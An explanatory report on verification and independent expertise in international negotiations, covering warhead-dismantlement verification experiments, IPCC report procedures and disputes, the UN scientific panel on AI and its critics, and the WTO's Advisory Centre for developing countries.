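The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. The two countries had more plutonium than they needed after the Cold War, and wanted a way to put some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret forms, such as weapon parts. Converting it to forms that weren't secret first could have taken decades.

*The Trilateral Initiative* (2008), by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes how the parties chose between four levels of ambition. The lowest covered only material that was no longer secret, and the highest would have followed each warhead from the moment it left its missile. They chose the second level, under which the IAEA would accept secret material without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. So even if the project had fully succeeded, it would have shown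 that plutonium had left the weapons programme, but not that anyone had dismantled a particular bomb.

The prototype was a large box with lights and a security system that would switch it off if anyone opened it. Each country would build the boxes used on its own soil, and its security officials would certify them. Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task in the project. The parties agreed in principle to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had settled how the agency would confirm that it could trust the box's results.

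By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model inspection agreement. Then President George W. Bush's administration withdrew support for the disarmament agenda that included the project, and President Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. In September 2002 they declared the work a success and closed it. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the talks meant to put it into practice never took place.

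Scientists from the two countries kept working on the box. Mayhew writes that by 2010 they had demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials. The host's doubt was therefore closer to being resolved than the inspector's, since the IAEA had still not authenticated the box.

States without nuclear weapons had only a small part in this work. The IAEA was their main representative, though project staff also held technical workshops at a plutonium fuel plant in Japan and a European Commission laboratory in Italy.

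### Norway and Britain change places

Norway has no nuclear weapons, but in 2007 its experts began working with Britain's on how to verify that a state has dismantled a warhead. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) described this as the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had attempted such research together. The two countries designed an information barrier, and each built a copy. It used ordinary commercial components, ran on batteries, and deleted its data as soon as it had shown the result. Inspectors could have the host replace any module and then examine the one it removed.

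In June 2009 Britain and Norway tried out a whole inspection at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, partly to avoid passing on secrets and partly to see the problem from the other side. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

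The host supplied nearly all the equipment, so the inspectors needed marks that the host could not copy. They mixed glitter into glue, spread it on the host's seals and photographed the random pattern. Later they flicked between old and new photographs to see whether anyone had swapped a seal. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times there were more inspectors than hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

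The inspectors used the information barrier four times and got a green light each time. They concluded with high confidence that the host's declared objects had gone through the declared process. But none of their methods could show that the object they started with was an Odin bomb, so they could have tracked a fake from start to finish. Specialists call this the "initialization problem".

In December 2010 the teams returned to their natural roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited an area of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that was not used for dismantling warheads. The British hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that the inspectors learned much less this time. They got no building plans and no details of how the containers were made, and fire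 and explosives rules limited what they could do. They left without a clear idea of how the site fitted into the dismantling process.

Luvania had called Torland's cooperation "exemplary" in 2009. But when the host was cautious, the inspectors could not even design a strategy for using the radiation detector. The two governments concluded that only clear procedures, agreed beforehand, protect a party if the other's behaviour changes. A delegation would therefore benefit from getting its inspectors' rights into the treaty while the host still wants it to sign.

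Norway contributed one of the two prototypes and also influenced the design. Its scientists had no access to weapon secrets, so the teams had to design the device without using any, and could therefore plan to publish the details. The British reported that the Norwegians challenged their long-held opinions. The two teams found that a state without nuclear weapons could help keep track of a warhead during dismantlement, but they could not say what part such a state might play in establishing that the warhead was real.

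In 2012 the teams tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams each. They then made the analysis more accurate. The version they described in 2015 could check in a laboratory whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold, but they stressed that it was a research tool.

They also began to separate trust from confidence, with help from King's College London. A state may trust its partner and still be unable to tell if the partner starts cheating. Hosts and inspectors became friendlier during the exercises, and the governments warned that inspectors could mistake growing trust in the host for confidence in the process. A state that cannot judge the instruments is especially likely to make this mistake, because the host's manner is one of the few things it can judge.

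### A partnership of thirty countries

In late 2014 the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, brought more countries into this work through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). By June 2024 its members were 30 countries and the European Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024). Most members have no nuclear weapons. Russia and China sent observers to early meetings but did not join.

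In its first phase, up to 2017, the partnership worked out procedures for monitoring the dismantling of a weapon. The second phase, from 2018 to 2019, covered the steps before and after dismantling and included five exercises and demonstrations, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. France and Germany ran one of them in 2019 at Jülich, a German research centre, focusing on procedures and on how the two sides dealt with each other. According to the IPNDV, they repeated the exercise in April 2022 with more advanced measuring equipment.

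In June 2022 more than 50 people from 19 countries met in Brussels to work through how inspectors could follow warheads during transport and years of storage. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that tough challenges remain but that states with and without nuclear weapons should be able to monitor dismantlement together.

The participants had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and none of them had to protect a real warhead from a real rival. The value of the training is easier to believe, because a Belgian or German official who has argued over seals and shrouds for a week will recognise a bad inspection clause in a draft treaty. Norway and Britain gave students similar practice in six exercises from 2013, with participants from countries including Egypt and South Africa.

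### Comparing two objects without measuring either

To avoid recording the secret at all, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in 2014 to compare a warhead with another that the inspectors already accept as genuine. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a "zero-knowledge proof" convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The host shines a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto a row of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the warhead's secret interior. To hide this image, the host preloads each detector with the number of counts that the genuine warhead will block. Suppose each detector would record 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way. With invented figures for three detectors, the sums look like this.

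| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through the genuine warhead (secret) | 700 | 300 | 900 |
| Counts the host loads beforehand (secret) | 500 | 900 | 300 |
| Total if the tested object is identical | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Neutrons that pass through a fake | 700 | 500 | 900 |
| Total if the tested object is the fake | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If the host is honest, each is about 1,200, a figure the inspector knew before the test, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

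A dishonest host could load 500, 700 and 300 to bring the fake to 1,200 everywhere. To guard against this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, one for the genuine warhead and one for the tested object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes where. If the host has matched one set to the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector puts that set behind the genuine warhead. The second detector then shows 1,000 behind the genuine warhead and 1,400 behind the fake, instead of 1,200. Over five rounds, each with new detectors and a new random choice, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

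Neutrons arrive at random, so real totals would vary by about 35 (roughly the square root of 1,200) either side of 1,200. Even this variation could leak the secret. If the host loaded exactly 500 counts by some perfect method, only the 700 neutrons from the warhead would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 26. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the 700 from that scatter. The host therefore loads the detectors with neutrons too, which vary in the same way, so the scatter is about 35 whatever the warhead looks like.

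*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of this idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes can't be hacked, and both sides can count the bubbles. A pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood stood in for the warhead.

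The researchers tested an identical pattern and four fakes. With the identical pattern, the counts varied about as much as chance would predict. Three fakes were clearly different: one had its cubes swapped from left to right, one had an extra steel cube, and one had a steel cube missing. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and chance alone would produce a mismatch that large 1.3% of the time. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have caught this fake, but one with a rate of 1% would have missed it. The researchers suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests.

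They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose there are ten objects, of which only the reference is genuine, and each test has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch. The host's best plan is to match nine sets of detectors to the nine fakes. The genuine set then has a 1 in 10 chance of being placed behind the genuine warhead. If it is placed elsewhere, the host still has up to a 10% chance of escaping detection. The host's total chance of cheating successfully is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to under 4%.

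### Objections and later experiments

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They praised the inspector's late choice of detectors and thought it would be useful with other instruments too. Their main objection was that the method proves only that objects are alike, so if the reference is an empty container, other empty containers will pass. The reference warhead must also be present at every test, so inspectors would have to guard it between visits.

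They also found that the method protects the secret only when everything works correctly. If the warhead is slightly misaligned, the edges of its parts show up in the totals. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors show the counts the host loaded, which amount to a negative of the design. Even an honest host therefore risks revealing the secret through a technical fault.

Another of their objections matters most to states that do not take part in the inspection. A zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who chose the challenges, because anyone else could suspect the two parties of inventing the record together. In arms control, other states also want to be convinced, but they would have to trust the inspector's coin toss, which gives each of them a strong reason to have one of its own people there.

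Later experiments used signals that differ between isotopes to detect fakes with the right shape but the wrong material. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique* (2017) describes a test that scrambles the measurement into a fingerprint useful only for comparison with another object's. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a simpler arrangement with a single neutron detector and a filter that hides the warhead's design.

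*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a new information barrier built from analogue circuits, with no software, and reports that it distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake. The parties still have to agree beforehand on what to measure, for how long, and which statistical test to apply. A state without a physicist would find it hard to negotiate any of these.

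### Why no treaty uses these methods

No treaty has yet applied any of these methods to a real warhead. The simplest reason is that none has needed to. American and Russian agreements limited weapons that were ready for use, and inspectors could work out their number by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

According to Mayhew, governments do not pay for this kind of research while there is no prospect of a treaty, and when a prospect appears, it can vanish before the work is done. The Trilateral Initiative fits this account, since the best demonstrations of its box came about eight years after the politicians had lost interest. Shea, however, thought that the legal side was ready in 2002 and that the two countries could have concluded agreements within months, which suggests that the initiative lacked political will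 more than technology.

The technology is not ready either. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system, because nobody could easily prove that a box had no hidden switch. In the exercises, the hosts were mostly pretending to have secrets, and nobody was trying hard to cheat.

The initialization problem will probably be the hardest to solve without a treaty. The best available answer is for inspectors to pick a warhead at random from those on active missiles, on the assumption that no country would defend itself with fakes. A nuclear power would have to let foreign inspectors choose one of its working weapons and monitor it until the inspections end.

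## Scientific assessment with authors from every region: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Seals, cameras and information barriers help verify narrow facts about one site or one container. Governments bargaining over climate change or AI also have broad questions, such as how fast a danger is growing and what would reduce it. Since 1988, they have put these questions about climate to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded by two UN agencies. Its unpaid authors assess published research and report every six or seven years, but the IPCC does no research itself. In 2026 the UN started a similar panel on AI but gave governments no say over the wording of its reports.

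### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. Each writes a long volume and a short summary for policymakers. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) give governments a part at nearly every stage:

1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. Member governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
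2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, a committee of experts whom governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts comment on a second draft, for at least eight weeks.
5. Governments comment on the summary, then meet to approve it line by line and accept the full volume.

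Authors answer review comments in writing, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers, so a government can see how authors responded to its objection.

Governments "approve" the summary by agreeing on every line. When they "accept" the full volume, they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. After acceptance, authors may change the chapters only to correct small errors or to match the approved summary, according to a second IPCC (2024) factsheet.

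The authors attend the approval session, where delegates propose changes. They decide whether a change is scientifically correct, according to the Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, and they can veto text they consider inaccurate, as Live Science explained during the approvals of 2014. But the veto doesn't prevent omissions, because an omission leaves no false statement to reject. When Finland wanted the summary of the latest synthesis report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, notes that sentences can also survive in a vaguer form.

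Governments take this trouble because they use the text in treaty talks. Hughes cites a box in the 2007 report that proposed how to share emission cuts between developed and developing countries. Negotiators in Bali argued over it the same year, though they eventually rejected its approach. Approval also binds governments to some extent, because a minister whose delegation agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary as the opinion of foreign scientists.

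### Quotas, travel money and scholarships

The IPCC tries to keep rich countries from running its assessments alone. Each working group normally has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and each region has reserved seats on the 34-member bureau. Author teams should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. Authors may also use some sources other than scientific journals, which helps where the best records of floods or harvests are in ministry reports.

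The IPCC (1996) adopted financial rules for a trust fund that pays for delegates and authors from poorer countries to attend meetings, usually one delegate per country. The IPCC also used its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize to start scholarships for doctoral students from developing countries.

IPCC reports also give fixed meanings to words of probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A delegate who cannot judge a climate model can still see how sure the authors are, and can ask why a new draft has dropped from "very likely" to "likely".

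### Who writes the reports, and whose research they read

Carbon Brief, a climate news site, counted authors by where they worked in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (2023). About 18% worked in the global South for the first assessment, in 1990, and 37% for the sixth, which ended in 2023. The IPCC's own figures are higher because they also include former communist countries. They show a share of 37% in the fifth assessment, 44% in the sixth and 51% in the seventh, for which the IPCC chose authors in 2025. The countries in the IPCC's count have more than four-fifths of the world's people.

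A smaller group writes the summaries, which most people read instead of the chapters. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the summary authors in the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States supplied 14%, and Germany and Britain 10% each. Thirteen of the 14 also had a co-chair or bureau member. By convention, two authors from each chapter join the drafting team, and co-chairs look for people with confident language skills who can defend a sentence in front of delegates. Drafting also adds to an already heavy unpaid workload, which scientists can take on more easily if their employer or government supports it.

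Climate research is more unevenly distributed than IPCC authorship. Carbon Brief found in 2021 that about 90% of the authors on the hundred most-cited climate papers of the previous five years worked in the global North, and fewer than 1% in Africa. Indra Overland and colleagues estimated in *Funding Flows for Climate Change Research on Africa* (2022) that 3.8% of the world's spending on climate research since 1990 had gone to African topics, and that African institutions received only 14.5% of that money. So a Kenyan author who joins a chapter on Africa will mostly assess studies that Europeans and Americans designed. The quota gives Kenya someone trained to assess research, but it does not fund the studies that Kenyans would have chosen to do.

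### Influence in the approval room

Hughes reports that governments often get the final draft a day before the session opens, and sometimes only an hour before. A large delegation can divide the pages among specialists. A single delegate has to read everything, then choose between small groups that meet at the same time to settle disputed passages. Chasek and Rajamani saw the same problem at environmental conferences. Long sessions make this worse. The approval of the synthesis report at Interlaken in March 2023 ran two days over, and many delegates from poorer countries left before the end to catch their flights.

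IPCC approval sessions moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, which removed the cost of travel. *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations* (2024), by Patrick Bayer and colleagues, found that governments did not, in general, send more delegates or speak more online. Delegates in distant time zones, especially in the Pacific and East Asia, found it harder to take part.

Some developing countries do well in these sessions because they arrive with experts and a position. At the first synthesis session, in 1990, the Brazilian delegation brought a new study that contradicted the draft's account of tropical deforestation. EcoWatch lists the United States, China and Saudi Arabia among the countries that weakened the latest synthesis. Saudi Arabia counts as a developing country in the climate talks. Line-by-line approval therefore mostly favors governments with staff. Many poor countries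 have the same right to object but seldom use it.

### When poorer countries contested the numbers

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked countries by how much they were adding to global warming, and put Brazil, China and India in the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). Both sides accepted that oceans and plants absorb roughly half of what people emit. Agarwal and Narain objected that the institute had credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, so that the more a country polluted, the more credit it got. They shared the credit by population instead.

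With invented figures for a world of two countries, where people emit 100 units and nature absorbs 50, the difference looks like this.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 300 million |
| Emissions | 80 | 20 |
| Net emissions, with absorption shared by emissions | 40 | 10 |
| Net emissions, with absorption shared by population | 67.5 | −17.5 |

Country B causes a fifth of the problem by the first method and none of it by the second. An index of which countries are to blame will influence who has to pay, even if, as defenders of the ranking could say, it described present emissions and did not decide who should cut them. The 1992 climate convention recognised that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low. Agarwal and Narain had made that case with published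 data and simple arithmetic, but they cannot have all the credit, because many governments were also pressing it by then.

The next quarrel took place inside the IPCC, over a chapter of its 1995 report in which economists estimated the damage from climate change, including deaths, in dollars. Economists infer the value of safety from what people pay for it. If 10,000 people each pay $150 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. People with a tenth of the income might pay $15 each, or $150,000 in total. The chapter valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest.

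India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, urged other governments to reject the figures, and a small London campaign group, the Global Commons Institute, gave delegates counter-arguments. Governments could not agree on the summary in Geneva in July 1995 and finished it in Montreal in October. The summary recorded that there was no consensus on how to value lives statistically or add them up across countries. The economists left their chapter unchanged, replying that they had measured what people pay for safety and had made no claim about what a person is worth.

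Later studies often answered the objection with "equity weights". If an extra dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, the $150,000 becomes $1.5 million and the difference disappears. Choosing the weight is an ethical decision, and a diplomat can argue about it once someone has shown where it enters the calculation. The dispute arose even though two of the chapter's seven lead authors worked in New Delhi. India's government changed the outcome by objecting at the approval stage.

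India was right on a plainer question of fact a few years later. The 2007 report warned that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by a retired government glaciologist, V. K. Raina, that found no sign of such a rapid collapse. Few other governments in the region had a glaciologist who could have written it. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date had no sound basis. It came from a campaign group's report, and reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. The IPCC now has a protocol for handling suspected errors.

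In 2014, governments disagreed over how the IPCC grouped countries. Its volume on limiting emissions used the World Bank's four income groups, which showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries such as China. The 1992 climate convention instead lists developed countries that carry heavier obligations. Several developing countries feared that the income groups would be used to argue for moving some of them onto that list. At the approval session in Berlin, governments removed the figures that used income groups from the summary, though the figures stayed in the full volume.

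The authors disagreed about whether this was censorship. In the journal *Science* that July, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the groupings as useful information that governments had removed. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that any way of grouping countries has political implications, and that authors should expect this and offer several groupings. ECO Magazine argued that such cuts draw attention to the missing text, because readers went to the technical summary for the longer version of a section on international cooperation. This mainly helps ministries that have staff to check the technical summary.

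The most recent dispute is over scenarios, the computer-generated paths by which the world might limit warming. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined 556 scenarios from the latest assessment in *Equity Assessment of Global Mitigation Pathways* (2024) and found that regions with about 60% of the world's people would still have below-average income per person in 2050. Taken alone, that finding is weaker than it sounds, since most people earn less than the average in any very unequal world. The energy figures are more troubling, because people in rich regions would still use far more energy than people in Africa and South Asia.

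Modellers reply that their programs find the cheapest places to cut emissions without specifying who pays. They also take future incomes as an input, so Africa's continued poverty is an assumption rather than a result of the models. The IPCC had already stated in its 2022 summary that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity. But a finance minister who sees only the curves for coal and gas will not know that they depend on an assumption about poverty. Most of the scenarios come from a few modelling groups in Europe, the United States and Japan, so governments elsewhere have few of their own to compare.

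### What the American withdrawal changed

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. The IPCC has no treaty to renounce, and its rules count any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization as a member, so a later president could return by sending a delegation. The IPCC has lost one of its largest donors, which threatens the travel money that poorer countries depend on. The largest historical emitter is also now absent when governments approve the IPCC's reports, which lose some of their political value without the approval of every major government.

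American scientists can still take part because observer organisations may nominate authors. In 2025, when the government nominated nobody, a group of American universities nominated authors through a scientific society. These authors have to find their own travel money. The government's withdrawal had in practice begun by February 2025, when it kept its delegates away from an IPCC meeting in China and NASA ended its support for the office of the American co-chair of the third working group.

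### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year it publishes a review of existing research, which may inform policy but must not prescribe it. It may also issue short briefs on single topics. Military uses of AI are outside its remit, so it cannot advise on whether humans remain in control of AI weapons.

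Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel on AI. Guterres chose 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the panel would enable all states, "regardless of their technological capacity, to engage on an equal footing".

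The panel is very balanced by nationality. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. Eight are from African countries, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population. But nationality is only a loose guide to where experts work. Rita Orji, who is Nigerian, teaches in Canada, and Hoda Heidari, who is Iranian, teaches in the United States. The Algerian marine scientists Haas described changed their country's policy because they worked there and could talk to its ministers. The UN resolution contains no request for panel members to brief governments.

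The UN panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months, over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the United Nations. The IPCC's two rounds of review alone take at least 14 weeks. The UN panel plans to consult outside experts more widely after publication.

The panel has good reason to work quickly. It cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, put the figure at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. An assessment on the IPCC's seven-year schedule would be out of date before it appeared. But working quickly can put poorer countries at a disadvantage, even in climate science. In 2024 and 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree on a timetable for the next IPCC assessment, partly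 because India and others argued that a fast schedule would shut out authors and reviewers from developing countries.

Language also limits who can read the report. The UN's page for the *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in all six official languages but the full text only in English and French.

### The quarrel over government influence

Oweke, who represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in AI talks at the UN, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc asked for a light channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The agreed text does not say how the panel should make its rules. In the IPCC, an assembly of all member states decides such matters, but the AI panel's two co-chairs and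 up to three vice-chairs have to work out the procedures themselves.

Both sides could cite the IPCC. Poorer governments could note that they had used their right to edit its reports in 1995 and 2014, and that the IPCC had given climate science a standing that no group of independent professors could have. Richer governments could cite Saudi Arabia's use of the same right. Both positions were partly self-interested, because a country with its own AI experts loses little by giving up the right to question the panel's draft, while a country without them loses more.

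*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford, suggested giving governments limited power through a council of 40 elected states that would approve the yearly report. Any member could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes if all 40 voted. Under these rules, a single state could not have blocked a sentence as Saudi Arabia did in the IPCC. India could have put its 1995 objection in a footnote in its own words, though a state would still need someone able to write one.

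The General Assembly gave governments much less influence over the AI panel. They can question the co-chairs up to twice a year and comment on the finished report at the Global Dialogue. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so a government without a frontier lab could at least ask it a question.

Oweke reports that governments agreed more easily on two other threats, the technology companies and the UN's own agencies. They wanted to keep the companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms. They also wanted to keep the agencies out of the substance of the panel's work, and did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. According to the panel's report, that office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University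 helped with drafting and took instructions on content only from the panel.

### Criticism of the first report

A week after the panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown it was independent. Their first concern was funding. The panel's report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy with roots in the technology industry, but gives no amounts or conditions. The panel had also published no declarations of its members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterwards, but does not say that the public may see them. The researchers added that none of this was evidence of capture.

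Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing panel members' declarations of interest would let outsiders judge such allegations. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests. The IPCC is a poorer model in this respect, because a committee reviews its authors' declarations in confidence.

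The critics' second complaint was that the panel relied heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, even though it had warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Their example, the doubling time for software tasks, is not their strongest, since the estimate comes from METR, which does not develop models, although it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased ones. Their general point still holds, because a panel that only reviews published research depends on whoever is able to do the research, as the IPCC's African chapters do, and in AI that is mostly the companies.

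They also thought the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. The members declared a "broad consensus" and added that nobody had to endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points were in dispute. Tucker and colleagues asked for the competing views in full, a published method for settling them, and probability words with fixed meanings like the IPCC's. States with no experts would gain most from these changes. If they knew that nine members had doubted a claim, they would know where to seek a second opinion before signing anything that depended on that claim.

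The critics asked why frontier models and catastrophic risk got so much more space than the harms of existing systems, and suspected that the emphasis reflected the interests of prominent members. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. An IPCC delegation could have raised either point before publication.

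The critics also have connections, which their article discloses. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already had another assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN panel, leads the report. It concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers subjects such as jobs, schools and farming. The report's advisory panel has members from the 30 countries invited to the summit, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The advisers comment on the content for Bengio and promote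 the findings at home.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Bureaus that governments elect, mostly from government nominees | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The chair's team chooses writers, and governments nominate advisers |
| What governments can do to the text | Comment on drafts, then approve the summary line by line | Nothing before publication | Advise the chair through their nominees |
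| How often it appears | Every six or seven years | Yearly | About yearly |

More than 160 UN members have no adviser on the safety report. Each of the others has someone at home who has followed the drafting and can explain the report to a minister, much as Basham did for Canada on the seismic group. The UN panel includes more countries but has no such advisers.

A delegation that finds the same claim in both documents should not treat them as independent sources, because Bengio helps to lead both and the UN panel cites the safety report.

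The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026), in time for the second Global Dialogue on 3 and 4 May. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair that meeting, and before it they must seek common ground among governments on priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). In September 2027 the General Assembly will review its wider digital agreement and may decide whether the panel continues and on what terms. The developing countries' request for a channel between governments and the panel could come up again then.

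## Paying for the weaker party's own experts: the Advisory Centre on WTO Law

At the United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026 that launched the AI panel's first report, reporters asked what governments should do, and co-chair Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The panel therefore gives every government the same findings, and each has to work out for itself which clauses of a draft treaty would suit it. A government without experts cannot do that. In trade, such a government can turn to the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), an intergovernmental law office in Geneva whose lawyers take the side of the developing country that asks them.

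### Equal rights, unequal use

The WTO opened in 1995 with one dispute settlement system for all its members. A government that thinks another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If those fail, a panel hears the case. Until 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. A loser that keeps its illegal measure may face extra tariffs from the winner. No defendant can block a case, so Fiji can formally sue the United States on the same terms as the European Union can.

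To see which governments used their right to bring disputes to the WTO, Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, counted the 352 cases filed by the end of 2004.

| Income group | Share of world trade, 1999 | Share of complaints | Share of cases as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78.7% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| Upper middle | 6.8% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Lower middle | 12.1% | 12.5% | 10.2% |
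| Low | 2.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% |

Poorer countries seem to have filed complaints more often than one would expect from their trade. But India, then a low-income country, brought most of the 25 complaints in the bottom row. Of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, only Bangladesh had been a party to a dispute, and only once.

Nobody knows how many violations poor countries suffered, so nobody can say how many cases they should have brought. Guzman and Simmons looked instead at whom they chose to sue. They assumed that a government files a case only if

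K − P − C > 0

where K is the expected gain, P is the political cost, such as retaliation by the defendant, and C is the cost of the lawyers and officials. If fear of retaliation held poor countries back, they would avoid suing rich and powerful ones. If a shortage of lawyers held them back, they would save the few they had for the cases with the biggest gains, which are usually against large, rich markets. The choice of defendants fitted a shortage of lawyers, and the data gave no support to the fear of retaliation.

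Fear of retaliation may still deter poor countries from bringing disputes. An earlier study explained the number of disputes a country starts by how much it trades and with how many partners, and found no clear bias against poor countries. Bown (2005) objected that this approach assumes violations are spread evenly across markets, products and trading partners, whereas other research suggested that countries unable to retaliate suffer more of them. If so, a poor country might have many grounds for suing rich ones but be afraid to use most of them.

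Marc Busch, Eric Reinhardt and Gregory Shaffer surveyed WTO delegations. Busch reported in *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (2007) that 88% of respondents attributed the largest members' advantage to their greater legal capacity, meaning more and better-trained officials, experience, money for litigation and help from private companies. Only 48% attributed it to market power. Delegations could evidently give both answers. Trade officials also have an interest in saying that governments need more trade officials.

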